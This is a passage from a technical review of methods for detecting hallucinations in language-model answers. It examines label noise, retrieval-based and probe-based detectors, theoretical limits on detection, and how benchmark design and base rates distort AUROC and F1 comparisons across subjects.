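| Random flips | 0.611 | 0.613 | 0.620 |

Random label flips gave the lowest F1 for four of the five detectors that Chen and colleagues tested. This result does not support the finding listed in their introduction, that errors which depend on the sample hurt detection significantly, as opposed to random ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree mostly about borderline answers, which detectors often get wrong anyway, while random flips also mislabel easy ones.

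The labels from the language-model judge were the least accurate but produced the highest scores. The detector that rose from 0.692 to 0.929 is also a language-model judge and uses the same basic prompt as the judge that made the labels. The two probably make many of the same mistakes, which count as correct.

Training a detector on wrong labels can also make it worse. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B on each set of labels and tested it on the original ones, F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643. They found no significant difference between random and sample-dependent errors here either. According to Menon and colleagues, random errors in training data do not change which ranking is best, but a detector needs more examples to learn that ranking.

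### What changing the annotator can reveal

One way to check labels is to have a stronger model redo them. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations, using labels from Claude Sonnet 4 with web search. They then had the more capable Claude Opus 4 relabel 224 of the test answers. With the new labels, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.923 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.933 to 0.941 on Llama 3.3 70B.

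The probes learned from Sonnet's labels, so if they had mainly learned mistakes peculiar to Sonnet, their scores should have fallen when Opus did the labeling. The scores didn't fall, which is good evidence against this problem. The result also suggests that replacing Sonnet with Opus would do little to raise the ceiling on measured accuracy for this test set.

However, the two annotators could make the same mistakes, because both are Anthropic models and both depend on what a web search can find. Obeso and colleagues also counted an entity as hallucinated when the annotator chose "Insufficient Information", so both models could mislabel a real but obscure person. A probe could then score well partly by recognizing obscure entities.

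Their other checks found more labeling errors than the small change in AUROC might suggest. A human annotator agreed with Sonnet's label on 84% of 50 entities. When the researchers inserted 904 errors into rewritten Wikipedia passages, Sonnet found 729 of them (81%), but it also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities it examined. They did not break down their comparison of Sonnet and Opus by subject, so it cannot show whether labels are worse in some subjects.

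### Whether a detector needs examples of false statements

In some subjects, people may be able to collect statements known to be true but struggle to find ones they can confidently label false. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a detector can learn from true statements alone.

One formal account of hallucination detection starts with a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. One of these worlds, K, is the real one, but the detector is not told which. It receives true statements one at a time, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also check whether any particular statement belongs to G, the set of everything the model under test might output. After each example, it guesses whether G contains anything outside K. It succeeds if its guesses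 are all correct from some point on.

Suppose statement *n* is "this star will flare at least *n* times", and the model outputs every such statement. If the star flares forever, the model never hallucinates. If it flares exactly five times, every statement from the sixth onward is false, and the detector receives only the first five, repeated endlessly. To succeed in that case, the detector must eventually flag the model as hallucinating. But the sixth statement might then appear, followed by another long run of repeats, and later the seventh. If this continues forever, the model never hallucinates, yet the detector wrongly flags it infinitely many times.

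Karbasi and colleagues proved that detection from true statements is possible if and only if the same examples would let a learner work out which world is real. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that very few collections of possible worlds allow this. A learner that knows the real world can check the model's statements against it. Conversely, a working detector can identify the real world by treating each candidate world as if it were a model's output. The examples eventually rule out candidates that lack a true statement, and the detector rules out those that contain a false one.

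If the detector also sees false statements labeled as false, it can succeed for any list of worlds. It only has to check whether the model might say any of those statements. In the star example, it is enough to see "this star will flare at least six times" labeled as false.

The theorem depends on several idealized assumptions:

- Every statement is either true or false, and every label is correct.
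- In the version with false examples, every false statement eventually appears too.
- The detector has unlimited time and computing power, and there is no limit on how many examples it may need.
- The detector judges whether the model ever hallucinates, rather than whether a particular claim is false.

The theorem therefore sets no ceiling on AUROC, because a detector could fail to determine whether a model ever hallucinates and still rank most of its claims correctly. The positive result also has limited practical use, because nobody can supply every false statement in a subject. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and what happens if some of those examples are mislabeled.

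The theorem means that true examples alone offer no general guarantee for a subject where nobody can supply false ones. But people often know enough about a subject to create false examples. If a reliable record gives someone's birth year as 1867, every other year is wrong, so a researcher can create as many false examples as needed. These may be poor substitutes for a model's own mistakes. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a detector that reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had produced wrong answers on request, but the same method reached only 0.663 on the natural errors in TRIVIA+.

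Menon and colleagues describe another way to do without labeled errors, which is to train a classifier to separate a clean sample of one class from an unlabeled mixture of both. Applied to hallucinations, this would mean separating outputs known to be sound from a pool of unchecked ones. The sound outputs in the pool act like random label errors, so the best ranking stays the same. The method requires the known sound outputs to be representative of all the sound outputs in the pool, so it does not contradict the theorem. A representative sample may be hard to get in a subject where people can confirm only the easy claims.

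Consistency-based detectors need no labeled examples. The theorem does not directly apply to them because they use how often a model gives each answer, information that the theorem's detector does not have. But they depend on false answers varying more than true ones. If a model would give exactly the same answers whether a claim was true or false, a detector that uses only those answers must give the same verdict in both cases.

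Detectors that work without labels still need labels for testing. Such a detector might work well in a subject where nobody can label the outputs, but nobody could measure its accuracy there.

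## Detectors that look up evidence

A detector that checks claims against sources can also score badly when the evidence is missing, hidden or impractical to read, even if every label in the test is right.

But a search can fail even when the evidence exists. In *JointCQ*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared search-based detectors on the same 1,000 answers to general questions. One detector, HaluAgent, left 50 answers as unverifiable. Their own detector, JointCQ, left only 16, so it reached a verdict on at least 34 of HaluAgent's 50. Unless those verdicts were mostly guesses, the evidence was available and HaluAgent failed to find or use it.

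### How the search works and where it fails

Most of these detectors work in four steps. Suppose a model answers a question about *War and Peace* with "He finished it in 1869." The detector first rewrites this as a claim that makes sense by itself, such as "Leo Tolstoy finished *War and Peace* in 1869." It then writes a search query, retrieves web pages or database records, and has a model judge whether they support the claim. Each step can fail because of the detector or the subject matter.

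| Step | Failure of the detector | Difficulty in the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Extract claims | Leaves "he" unexplained, or skips a claim | The text is too vague to contain a definite claim |
| Write a query | Asks about the wrong detail | Several people or substances share a name |
| Retrieve evidence | Reads a short extract when the answer is further down the page | No source exists, or the public cannot read it |
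| Judge the claim | Misreads the source | Good sources conflict |

Extracting claims, the first step, is hard to do reliably. When Xu and colleagues generated training data for JointCQ, only 61.8% of the extracted claims passed a check for making sense on their own at the first attempt. Formatting can also make a simple extractor miss claims. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) used fixed rules to find chemical formulas in models' answers, but the rules could not read subscript characters, as in C₉H₈O₄. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes formulas with these characters. Half of the formulas it was scored on were wrong, and the detector caught almost none of them.

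Polat and colleagues also tried a live database search. It found the correct formula for all 141 molecules in their test but returned a record for only 27 of 127 crystals. The search could not match some names to a formula, and for others it found the wrong form of the right substance. For rutile, for example, it returned a different crystal form of titanium dioxide. The researchers had reference values for these crystals, so the evidence existed but the search did not find it.

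### Four detectors on the same chemical claims

Chemistry makes a good test of search-based detection because many of its claims are definite and public databases hold the answers. Polat and colleagues gave 528 prompts to Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B, then ran four detectors on the resulting claims:

- The database checker extracts a value and compares it with a database record. A formula must match exactly, while an energy can differ within a set tolerance.
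- The model judge is a strong language model with no access to tools.
- The consistency check samples eight answers and flags a claim if the most common answer appears no more than twice.
- Semantic entropy uses the same eight answers but groups them by meaning.

The table gives recall (the share of wrong claims that a detector flags), followed by precision (the share of flagged claims that are wrong). Formation energy is the energy change when a compound forms from its elements, and a space group describes a crystal's symmetry.

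| Type of claim | Share wrong | Database checker | Model judge | Consistency | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 22% | 0.92 / 0.51 | 0.71 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.93 / 0.31 |
| Formation energy | 31% | 0.31 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.36 | 0.57 / 0.51 |
| Space group | 6% | 0.69 / 0.20 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.17 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.27 |

The consistency check does well on formulas because models that don't know a formula tend to guess a different one each time. For rare compounds, the most common of the eight answers made up only 21% of them on average. Space groups show the opposite pattern. A recall of 0.17 means that for most wrong space groups, at least three of the eight answers agreed. (There were only 16 wrong space groups, so the figures in that row are rough.)

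On formation energy, the consistency check has the highest recall, flagging 67% of the wrong claims, while the database checker flagged 31%. But models give scattered numbers for formation energies even when their main answer is right, so the consistency check also raises many false alarms. Its recall and precision imply that it flagged about 54% of the correct claims. Semantic entropy flagged 57% of the wrong claims and, by the same calculation, about 25% of the correct ones, which makes it more useful here despite its lower recall.

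The database checker's low recall on formation energy is harder to explain. Polat and colleagues attribute it to extraction, but their extractor found a value in 92% of the formation-energy answers, compared with 80% for formulas and 54% for space groups. The checker also has to match each value to the right compound, and it may fail at that step. Reference values existed for all three types of claim, so missing evidence cannot explain why the checker's recall ranged from 0.31 to 0.92.

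Low recall was also what limited the researchers' attempts to correct the models. When the checker flagged a wrong claim and gave the model the reference value, the model corrected itself 80% to 97% of the time. Ignoring correct answers that the process spoils, the remaining error rate is:

remaining errors = original errors × (1 − recall × repair rate)

For formulas, recall during correction was 0.82 and the repair rate was 0.97, so the equation predicts that the error rate will fall from 22% to 4.5%. The measured rate was about 4%. For formation energies, recall during correction was only 0.19, and the error rate fell from 31% to 24%.

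A detector can also flag correct claims when its database holds a different kind of value from the one claimed. The band gap of a material is the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. A simple check flagged 116 band gaps as wrong, but 107 of them were correct laboratory measurements. The database held computed values, which are usually 1 to 2 electronvolts lower. When the researchers accepted either kind of value, the error rate fell from 34.6% to zero.

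### When the reference exists but does not support the claim

In open-ended answers, checking that a source exists is much easier than checking what it supports. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests the two separately. The benchmark has 950 opening questions in law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two more. Models must cite sources for their claims, and a judge model looks for each cited source and reads it, including PDFs. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist, if its details are wrong, or if it doesn't fully support the claim.

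The table shows hallucination rates from February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were among the strongest models. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions instead of checking citations, and the rate is the share of responses with at least one hallucination.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
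| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

These figures measure how often models hallucinate, not how well detectors work in each subject. They also show that a gap between subjects can depend heavily on access to sources. Opus 4.5 hallucinated far more in medicine than in law without search, but slightly less in medicine with it.

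Search improved the references more than the claims attached to them. On research questions, it cut GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate of bad references from 28.1% to 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still lacked support. The judge counts any claim with a bad reference as unsupported, so about 45% of all claims cited a real source that did not support them. A detector that only checked whether references exist would miss these claims.

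The judge has to read the full source to catch such errors, but an earlier detector called SAFE reads only the short extracts that a search engine displays. Fan and colleagues compared both with human verdicts on more than 120 claims from ten research answers. Their judge agreed with the humans on whether the source supported the claim 87.9% of the time, and SAFE agreed 81.8% of the time. SAFE had too little context in about half of the cases that only their judge got right. For example, it rejected a true claim about particle physics because the extracts showed only the general topic of the cited review.

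The judge is instructed not to count a claim as a hallucination if it can't open the legal source, but to count it as one if the citation is too ambiguous to trace. It also rejected a genuine US appeals court citation because it couldn't confirm the page numbers online. A subject with many sources the judge can't open could therefore appear to have fewer hallucinations than it does, while a subject with hard-to-trace citations could appear to have more.

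Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions across five fields and saw no clear differences between the fields. In two of them, art and research, they compared real but obscure items with invented ones. Models hallucinated more about the obscure items and declined to answer more often about the invented ones.

### False alarms in cardiology

A detector can misjudge many claims even when its sources are complete and carefully checked. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) converted four European heart guidelines into 627 records and checked the tables and figures by hand. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory. For each claim in the answers, GPT-4.1-mini read five retrieved passages and decided whether they supported it, refuted it or left it open. The study tested four retrieval methods three times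 each.

They then reviewed all 606 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had marked as refuted:

| What the review found | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 | 47% |
| Correct claim that the detector misjudged | 235 | 39% |
| Correct according to another source, and not contradicted by the guidelines | 50 | 8% |
| Matches a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Depending on the retrieval method, 44.7% to 50.6% of flagged claims were true hallucinations. Most of the false alarms were plain misjudgments. Only the flags in the last two rows, about 14% of the total, came from problems with the evidence, because medical sources differ and guidelines change.

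When GPT-5.4, a stronger model, reread the same passages, it also refuted 113 of the 235 claims that GPT-4.1-mini had misjudged. The two models may share some weaknesses because both come from OpenAI. Many of the claims depend on small differences in a threshold, a patient group or the strength of a recommendation, which are easy to misread in a short passage.

A single run caught only 36% to 41% of the known hallucinations, and combining three runs raised this to between 71% and 80%. These figures leave out hallucinations that no run flagged. To look for those, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. From this sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 out of 14,274. Adding those to the 284 hallucinations that the detector flagged gives an overall recall of about 39%, but the sample is so small that the true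 figure could plausibly be from 23% to 75%.

### Whether searching or judging is the weak point

Masimov and colleagues conclude that the judging step limits their system. For general questions, Xu and colleagues conclude instead that writing claims and queries limited accuracy more than the final judgment did.

JointCQ uses one fine-tuned model to write both the claims and the search queries. When Xu and colleagues searched for the text of each claim instead of writing a separate query, the F1 score fell by 4.82 percentage points. Replacing the fine-tuned model with an ordinary one that wrote claims and queries in separate steps also reduced accuracy. To test the judge, Xu and colleagues had people label 100 claims using the retrieved evidence. The judge's labels matched theirs on 91.4% of the 93 claims that people considered verifiable.

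The ablations show that better claims and queries help. The evidence that judging matters less is weaker, because it comes from 93 claims and the people saw the same search results as the judge. The researchers also did not trace the system's wrong verdicts back to the step that caused them.

The two studies can be reconciled because they obtained evidence differently. Xu and colleagues searched the open web, where finding the right page is a large part of the work. Masimov and colleagues had already collected and organized the right documents, so the main difficulty was judging the claims.

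The studies also measured the judge in different ways. In the cardiology study, about 5% of the claims were hallucinated, and the detector raised false alarms on only about 2% of the sound ones. But sound claims were so common that these false alarms made up half of all flags. When few claims in a subject are hallucinated, a good judge can look unreliable.

### Checking facts without a search

A detector can sometimes judge a claim using only what a language model learned in training, which matters most when documents are missing. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on nine datasets, including claims about obscure subjects and claims in 25 languages. It also introduced INTRA, a method that reads a model's hidden states.

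INTRA first combines the hidden states at each layer into one list of numbers, giving more weight to the words that training has shown to be informative. A simple classifier turns each list into a probability that the claim is true, *p*. INTRA then combines the probabilities from the middle third of the layers:

INTRA score = b + Σ βₗ × q(pₗ)

Here *l* is the layer, *q* puts the layers' probabilities on a common scale, and *b* and the weights β are learned in training. The table compares this method's average AUROC with that of two simpler methods. Both ask the same model to rate the claim, but only one gives it five extracts from a web search.

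| Model | Rating with search | Rating without search | INTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.777 | 0.747 | 0.777 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.782 | 0.722 | 0.728 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.765 | 0.691 | 0.695 |
| Average | 0.775 | 0.720 | 0.733 |

INTRA matched the search-based method on Llama and fell behind it on the other two models. It had the best average of the search-free methods on these small models and took about a twentieth as much computing time as the search-based method. It also beat the other search-free methods tested on questions about the most obscure subjects, when questions were grouped by the popularity of their subjects. This last result is less impressive because the researchers trained INTRA on other questions from the same dataset.

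Search improved the simple rating method by only 0.03 to 0.07, and GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 0.840 without any search. A detector can therefore do better than guessing without documents. However, the search-based method was basic and read only short extracts, a weakness Fan and colleagues also found in SAFE. A detector that reads full sources might have a larger advantage.

### What an observer who sees only text can know

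In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (March 2026), Mason and Anand present a theoretical result about claims that take too many resources to check. They consider the question "What did Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study conclude about mitochondrial decay?" An honest model should report the conclusion in world A, where the study exists, and decline to answer in world B, where it does not.

Their first theorem assumes that the model's response depends only on the question. Suppose honesty means responding correctly with probability at least 1 − ε. The question is the same in both worlds, so an honest model would have to report the conclusion with probability at least 1 − ε and also decline with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is less than 0.5, these probabilities add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

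This proves only that one fixed model cannot be honest in both worlds. A model trained in world A might have had the study in its training data, and would then differ from a model trained in world B.

The second theorem allows the model to look up documents but assumes that it learns from a supervisor who sees only its text and can do only a limited amount of checking. It also assumes that some plausible answer would take more checking than that limit allows in either world. The supervisor then sees the same thing in both worlds and gives the same reward, so the model cannot learn from the reward to give that answer in one world and decline in the other. Adding more judges does not help if each sees only what the previous one passed on.

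The theorem assumes that some answers cannot be checked within a given budget, but it does not estimate how many there are in any subject. It sets no ceiling on AUROC, since a text-only detector may still do better than chance across many claims. In Mason and Anand's experiment, response length alone gave an AUROC of 0.63. A budget can also cover more claims as checking gets cheaper. Human annotators spent about ten hours on ten answers from HalluHard, while the automated judge's web searches cost about $0.11, plus the cost of running the model.

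The theorem also does not apply to an observer who can see more than the text. Mason and Anand asked four small models 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, and 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. They then checked the most suspicious 30% of responses and replaced any fabrications with a refusal to answer. This raised the share of acceptable responses to 87.6% when they chose which responses to check by length, and to 90.2% when they chose by entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was about each word.

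Entropy failed to detect invented citations because the models predicted the words in invented references with more certainty than those in real ones. For questions about citations, the researchers instead looked up whether the source existed, and accuracy rose to 91.8%.

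## How to compare detection accuracy across subjects fairly

Cherif ran six detectors on answers from four small open models and published a table of detection scores by subject, which looks like a ranking of subjects from easy to hard. The version below adds the base rates and the number of answers in each class.

| Domain | Dataset | Mean AUROC | Base rate | Hallucinated / sound answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
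| Commonsense | ARC-Challenge | 0.660 | 2.5% | 5 / 195 |
| Scientific | TruthfulQA | 0.600 | 93% | 186 / 14 |
| Open-domain | Natural Questions | 0.545 | 74% | 148 / 52 |

The scores measure how six detectors did on these 600 answers. The rows differ in much more than subject, so the scores don't establish that hallucinations are easier to detect in common sense than in science.

### One dataset for a whole subject

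The domain names fit the questions poorly. ARC-Challenge, the "commonsense" dataset, consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, the "scientific" one, covers common misconceptions. If ARC-Challenge were labeled "science" instead, science would appear to be the easiest domain, even though the scores would be the same.

Two datasets on the same subject can also give different results. GSM8K and SVAMP both contain school mathematics problems. When Li and colleagues tested a version of SelfCheckGPT on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, its AUROC was 0.610 on GSM8K and 0.858 on SVAMP. That gap is more than twice the gap between the top and bottom rows of Cherif's table. With only one dataset per subject, we can't tell whether a difference comes from the subject or the dataset.

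Answer format matters too. ARC-Challenge is multiple choice, while the other two datasets in the table ask for open answers. Two random guesses among four options agree a quarter of the time, so a consistency-based detector will miss some guesses that would have differed on an open question. Multiple-choice answers are also easier to label because the annotator only needs the answer key.

Some subjects have longer documents than others. Chen and colleagues found that their detectors' F1 scores fell by 0.09 to 0.23 when the supplied text was longer than 5,000 characters. A test of legal contracts could therefore look harder than a test of news stories just because contracts are longer.

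### When a few answers decide the score

All five hallucinations in the "commonsense" row came from one model, SmolLM2-1.7B. The other three models made no errors there, so their individual AUROCs are undefined. Each error accounts for a fifth of the score, so moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.2.

Cherif's consistency-based detector scored 0.932 on this dataset across all four models, but 0.778 on SmolLM2's answers alone. The combined score is higher because it also compares SmolLM2's five errors with correct answers from the other models. The two scores imply that the detector ordered about 98% of those pairs correctly. SmolLM2's answers probably vary more in general, so the detector was partly telling the models apart.

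The "scientific" row has the opposite problem, with only 14 sound answers from four models. Cherif argues that the row's high hallucination rate provides ample examples for a robust test, but AUROC needs sound answers as well. The highest score for any single combination of detector, model and domain, 0.915, comes from this row.

The margin of error for a detector's AUROC depends heavily on the size of the smaller class. For an AUROC of 0.75, a common approximation gives a 95% margin of error of about ±0.25 with 5 hallucinated and 195 sound answers, ±0.10 with 50 of each, and ±0.04 with 250 of each.

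Cherif also reversed the scores of three detectors that tended to rank sound answers as more suspicious than hallucinated ones. On the "commonsense" questions, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.30 to 0.70. If the domain's mean is a simple average of the six detectors, this reversal alone added about 0.07 to it, more than the gap between the "commonsense" and "scientific" rows. Reversing a detector's scores is fair if researchers choose the direction using separate labeled answers. If they use the test answers, even a useless detector will score 0.5 or above.

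### Base rates and pooled scores

The base rate has a large direct effect on F1. A detector that flags every answer has an F1 of 2p ÷ (1 + p), where p is the base rate. The table compares that F1 with the average F1 of Cherif's six detectors, each with a cutoff tuned on the same domain.

| Domain | Average F1 of the six detectors | F1 from flagging every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.05 |
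| Scientific | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Open-domain | 0.82 | 0.85 |

Measured by F1, detection seems to work far better on the "scientific" questions than on the "commonsense" ones. But on the "scientific" questions, the detectors did worse than a rule that ignores the answers. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly misleading result in two sets of conversations where one label was much more common than the other. Two automatic measures classified every response as hallucinated, yet their results largely matched those of more accurate detectors.

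Base rates can also distort AUROC if researchers pool answers from several subjects before computing it. Suppose subjects A and B have 100 answers each, with 10 hallucinations in A and 80 in B. A detector gives every answer about A a score of 0 and every answer about B a score of 1. Within each subject all the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.50. The pooled set has 90 hallucinated and 110 sound answers, which make 9,900 pairs:

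| Hallucinated answer | Sound answer | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 80 × 90 = 7,200 | Correct |
| A | A | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tied |
| B | B | 80 × 20 = 1,600 | Tied |
| A | B | 10 × 20 = 200 | Wrong |

The pooled AUROC is (7,200 + ½ × 2,500) ÷ 9,900, or about 0.85, even though the detector's score depends only on the subject and not on whether an answer is true.

The same calculation for Cherif's 600 answers gives an AUROC of about 0.91 for a detector that uses only the name of the dataset each answer came from. The best real detector, which uses the model's rating of its own answer, had a pooled AUROC of 0.688. Pooling can also understate a detector's accuracy within each subject. The detector that retrieved evidence scored 0.62 on the "scientific" questions and 0.61 on the open-domain ones, but 0.454 on the pooled set. Computing AUROC separately for each subject and model,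 then averaging the results, avoids both problems.

### Clues in the wording

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested whether detectors rely on surface wording, using 22 detection methods, 12 models and six datasets. They ran all 22 methods on only one model, Llama 3.3 70B. They tested the other 11 with four detectors on two of the datasets.

Four of the datasets supply a correct and a hallucinated answer to each question, and the model reads them instead of writing its own. In HaluEval, for example, the answers come from ChatGPT. Wrong answers written on request may differ in style from right ones. The text-only baseline, TXTEMB, measures how similar the hallucinated answer is to the reference answer, with more weight on rarer words. (The published formula gives one score per pair of answers, so it doesn't explain how the baseline ranks the two answers within a pair.)

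The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for TXTEMB and three detectors.

| Method | HaluEval | MedHallu (medicine) | TruthfulQA | Legal cases | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TXTEMB (text only) | 0.98 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.89 | n/a | 0.77 |
| DRIFT | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SAPLMA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

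DRIFT is the researchers' own probe, and it looks at how hidden states change from layer to layer. It takes the hidden states at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the model, and averages each over the words of the answer. For each of the six pairs of layers *a* and *b*, it then computes:

φ(a, b) = [h_b − h_a, cos(h_a, h_b), ‖h_b − h_a‖]

Here *h* is the averaged hidden state. The first term is the change in *h* between the two layers, the second measures how closely the two states point in the same direction, and the third is the size of the change. A simple classifier turns the results for all six pairs into a probability that the answer is hallucinated.

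The changes between layers seem to add little. A simpler version of DRIFT, which joins the hidden states without subtracting them, averaged 0.883 on HaluBench and 0.718 on TruthfulQA across the 12 models. DRIFT averaged 0.879 and 0.669.

DRIFT's results on HaluEval show how much supplied answers can inflate a score. Its AUROC was 0.96 on those answers but 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The size of the drop is uncertain, because DRIFT's HaluEval score appears elsewhere in the paper as 0.91 and 0.64.

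All three detectors score close to 0.5 on the legal questions, but this doesn't mean detection is impossible there. TXTEMB reaches 0.89 on the same labels, so the labels can't be random. The detectors missed a pattern, although it may be about wording rather than law.

Among the datasets that Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe as freely generated, meaning that the model writes its own answers, the probes scored best on HaluBench. That description of HaluBench is doubtful because Patronus AI, which released it, built it from existing datasets, including HaluEval, and had a language model turn many correct answers into wrong ones. The 12 models also appear to share one set of 500 labels, which would make little sense if each had written its own answers.

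TXTEMB scores about 0.50 on HaluBench in the paper's diagram but 0.77 in its results table. DRIFT's 0.91 is well above both figures, so the probe probably detects something beyond the clues TXTEMB uses. However, recognizing an altered answer may be easier than recognizing a model's own mistake.

### RAGTruth with and without the document

RAGTruth is useful for testing whether unverifiable claims explain low scores, because each response comes with a document to check it against. According to *Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (2026), the dataset covers question answering, news summaries and text written from business data. Human annotators marked errors that conflict with the document or have no basis in it.

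Most of the methods Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on RAGTruth did little better than guessing, and they call the benchmark unsolved for detectors that read a model's internals. They report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but their table shows two outside that range. A probe that measures how much hidden states vary across ten sampled answers scored 0.78, and PRISM, another probe, scored 0.39.

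Other researchers have had much better results on the same dataset. *SIRIN* (2026) and *RAGognizer* (2026) include detectors that read the supplied document along with the answer. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) uses the hidden states of a separate model that reads the answer, and *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses internal features of two Llama 2 models.

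| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B judge, fine-tuned | 0.918 to 0.935 | *SIRIN* |
| GPT-5.4-mini judge, no fine-tuning | 0.820 to 0.888 | *SIRIN* |
| Best probe for each task | 0.828 to 0.880 | *SIRIN* |
| HDM-2-3B (question answering only) | 0.880 | *RAGognizer* |
| MiniCheck-7B (question answering only) | 0.631 | *RAGognizer* |
| Hidden states of a separate model | 0.80 to 0.85 | *Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* |
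| Features from inside Llama 2 | Above 0.80 | *Sparse Autoencoders* |

The best judges do well on RAGTruth, so its claims are checkable. MiniCheck scores low even with the document, so having the document isn't enough for accurate detection. Several detectors that use hidden states also score above 0.80, so a general lack of information inside models can't explain the near-chance results in *PARALLAX*.

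Hussain and Kantarcioglu's test setup is a more likely explanation. RAGTruth's labeled answers come from GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and three Llama 2 models, while their experiment used Llama 3.3 70B. If Llama 3.3 wrote new answers but the experiment kept the old labels, those labels would describe different text, and most detectors would score near chance. If Llama 3.3 read the original answers, the experiment did not test the model's own errors. The paper does not make clear which happened.

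Missing labels also make the scores in the table imperfect. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that RAGTruth's annotators left many hallucinated passages unlabeled, so correctly flagging one can count as a false alarm.

Splitting the data into training and test sets can also cause problems. RAGTruth includes answers from six models, so the same document can appear more than once. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) warns that answers about one document share wording and evidence, which a trained detector may recognize. Its remedy is to put all answers about a document in the same set.

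### A shared protocol in OpenHalDet

Li and colleagues remove several of these differences by running every detector in OpenHalDet on the same answers. They exclude answers that GPT-4o-mini labels as abstentions. For detectors that need repeated answers, each model under test writes five more, and all of these detectors use the same five. They split the answers into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with the same base rate in each part.

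The table gives AUROC by type of task. Both versions of SelfCheckGPT use the same five extra answers. One checks whether they contradict the main answer, while the other measures how similar the sentences are.

| Task | SAPLMA, Llama 3.1 8B | SAPLMA, Qwen3 8B | SelfCheckGPT (contradiction), Llama 3.1 8B | SelfCheckGPT (similarity), Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0.737 | 0.729 |
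| Answers from documents (RAGTruth) | 0.780 | 0.734 | 0.713 | 0.700 |
| News summaries | 0.666 | 0.650 | 0.644 | 0.615 |
| School mathematics | 0.833 | 0.755 | 0.810 | 0.734 |
| Science and mathematics theorems | 0.699 | 0.765 | 0.526 | 0.739 |
| Programming | 0.712 | 0.601 | 0.554 | 0.674 |
| Use of software tools | 0.932 | 0.898 | 0.665 | 0.788 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.682 | 0.635 | 0.661 | 0.738 |

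Theorem questions are the hardest task for one version of SelfCheckGPT and the second easiest for the other. Both versions were tested on the same questions, answers and labels, so the difference must come from how each one compares the answers.

News summaries are the most consistently difficult task, even though each summary can be checked against the original article. Li and colleagues divide the detectors into three families by how much access to the model they need, and every family averages between 0.54 and 0.61 on summaries for all four main models. The labels may be part of the problem. GPT-4o-mini's labeling instructions cover answers that match the reference and answers with invented facts, but not accurate summaries that pick a different point from the article.

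The shared protocol still leaves some doubts about individual scores. None of the more than 1,000 scores for the four main models is below 0.50, although many are close to it. Chance alone should have put some below 0.50, so Li and colleagues may have reversed any that were.

Some of the test sets also seem to be very small. On HotpotQA, all the scores for Qwen3 8B are multiples of 1/128, which suggests that the smaller class had at most eight answers. Self-evaluation scored 0.969 with Qwen3 8B but only 0.717 with Qwen3 14B.

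The same detector can also mean different things in different studies. Both OpenHalDet and *PARALLAX* tested Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA:

| Detector | *PARALLAX* | OpenHalDet |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradiction) | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| HaloScope | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| SEP | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| MIND | 0.53 | 0.83 |

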